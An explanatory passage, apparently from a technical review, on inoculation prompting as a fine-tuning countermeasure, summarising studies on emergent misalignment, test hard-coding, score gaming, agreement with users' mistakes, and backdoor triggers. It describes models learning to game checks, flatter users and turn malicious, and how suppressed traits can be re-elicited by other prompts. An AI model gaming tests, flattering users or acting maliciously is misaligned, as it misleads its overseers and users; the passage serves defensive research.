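A developer who knows which trait the data might teach can use inoculation prompting, a simple countermeasure that two groups published in October 2025. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is in use. This reverses the setup used by Azarbal and colleagues, who sampled responses with an instruction to hack and trained without it.

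In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits from such data. When every training prompt told the model that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This fits the SFT gradient, which pushes towards a target with strength 1 − π, where π is the probability the model already gives that target. If the instruction raises the probability that the model begins an answer in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.95, the strength of the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model learns whatever it does learn about Spanish together with the instruction, much as a model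 in conditional training learns to write bad text only on request.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general malice on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Early results on subliminal learning were also promising.

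In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after this training than before. The other experiments involved misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' mistakes, and abusive replies on Reddit. Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in each.

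*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* used a set-up close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers used scores that were easy to game to select the best of 50 responses from GPT-4.1-mini, then ran SFT on the selected responses. The model learned to game the scores, but changing the instructions in the training prompts prevented this.

The instruction's wording matters. In Wichers and colleagues' test on agreement with users' mistakes, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. They recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four tests, the correlation between this strength and how well the instruction worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule did not help with Qwen-2-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow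 instructions, because no instruction made it hack before training.

Inoculation also doesn't remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring it back, and in one case even "You write secure code" made an inoculated model misaligned. Inoculating against one trait can also affect another. For example, GPT-4.1 used capitals less often after inoculation against Spanish. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, applying the method to clean data did not significantly harm the intended skills, but applying it to the Reddit data made the model worse at following instructions. Both papers on inoculation prompting tested only SFT.

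The method also requires the developer to describe the trait, at least roughly. For backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off bad behaviour, an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without naming the trigger was enough. An instruction that didn't mention a trigger at all worked much less well. Inoculation is therefore easiest to use against faults a developer already expects, such as hacked tests or flattery, and harder to use against a trait hidden in a list of numbers.
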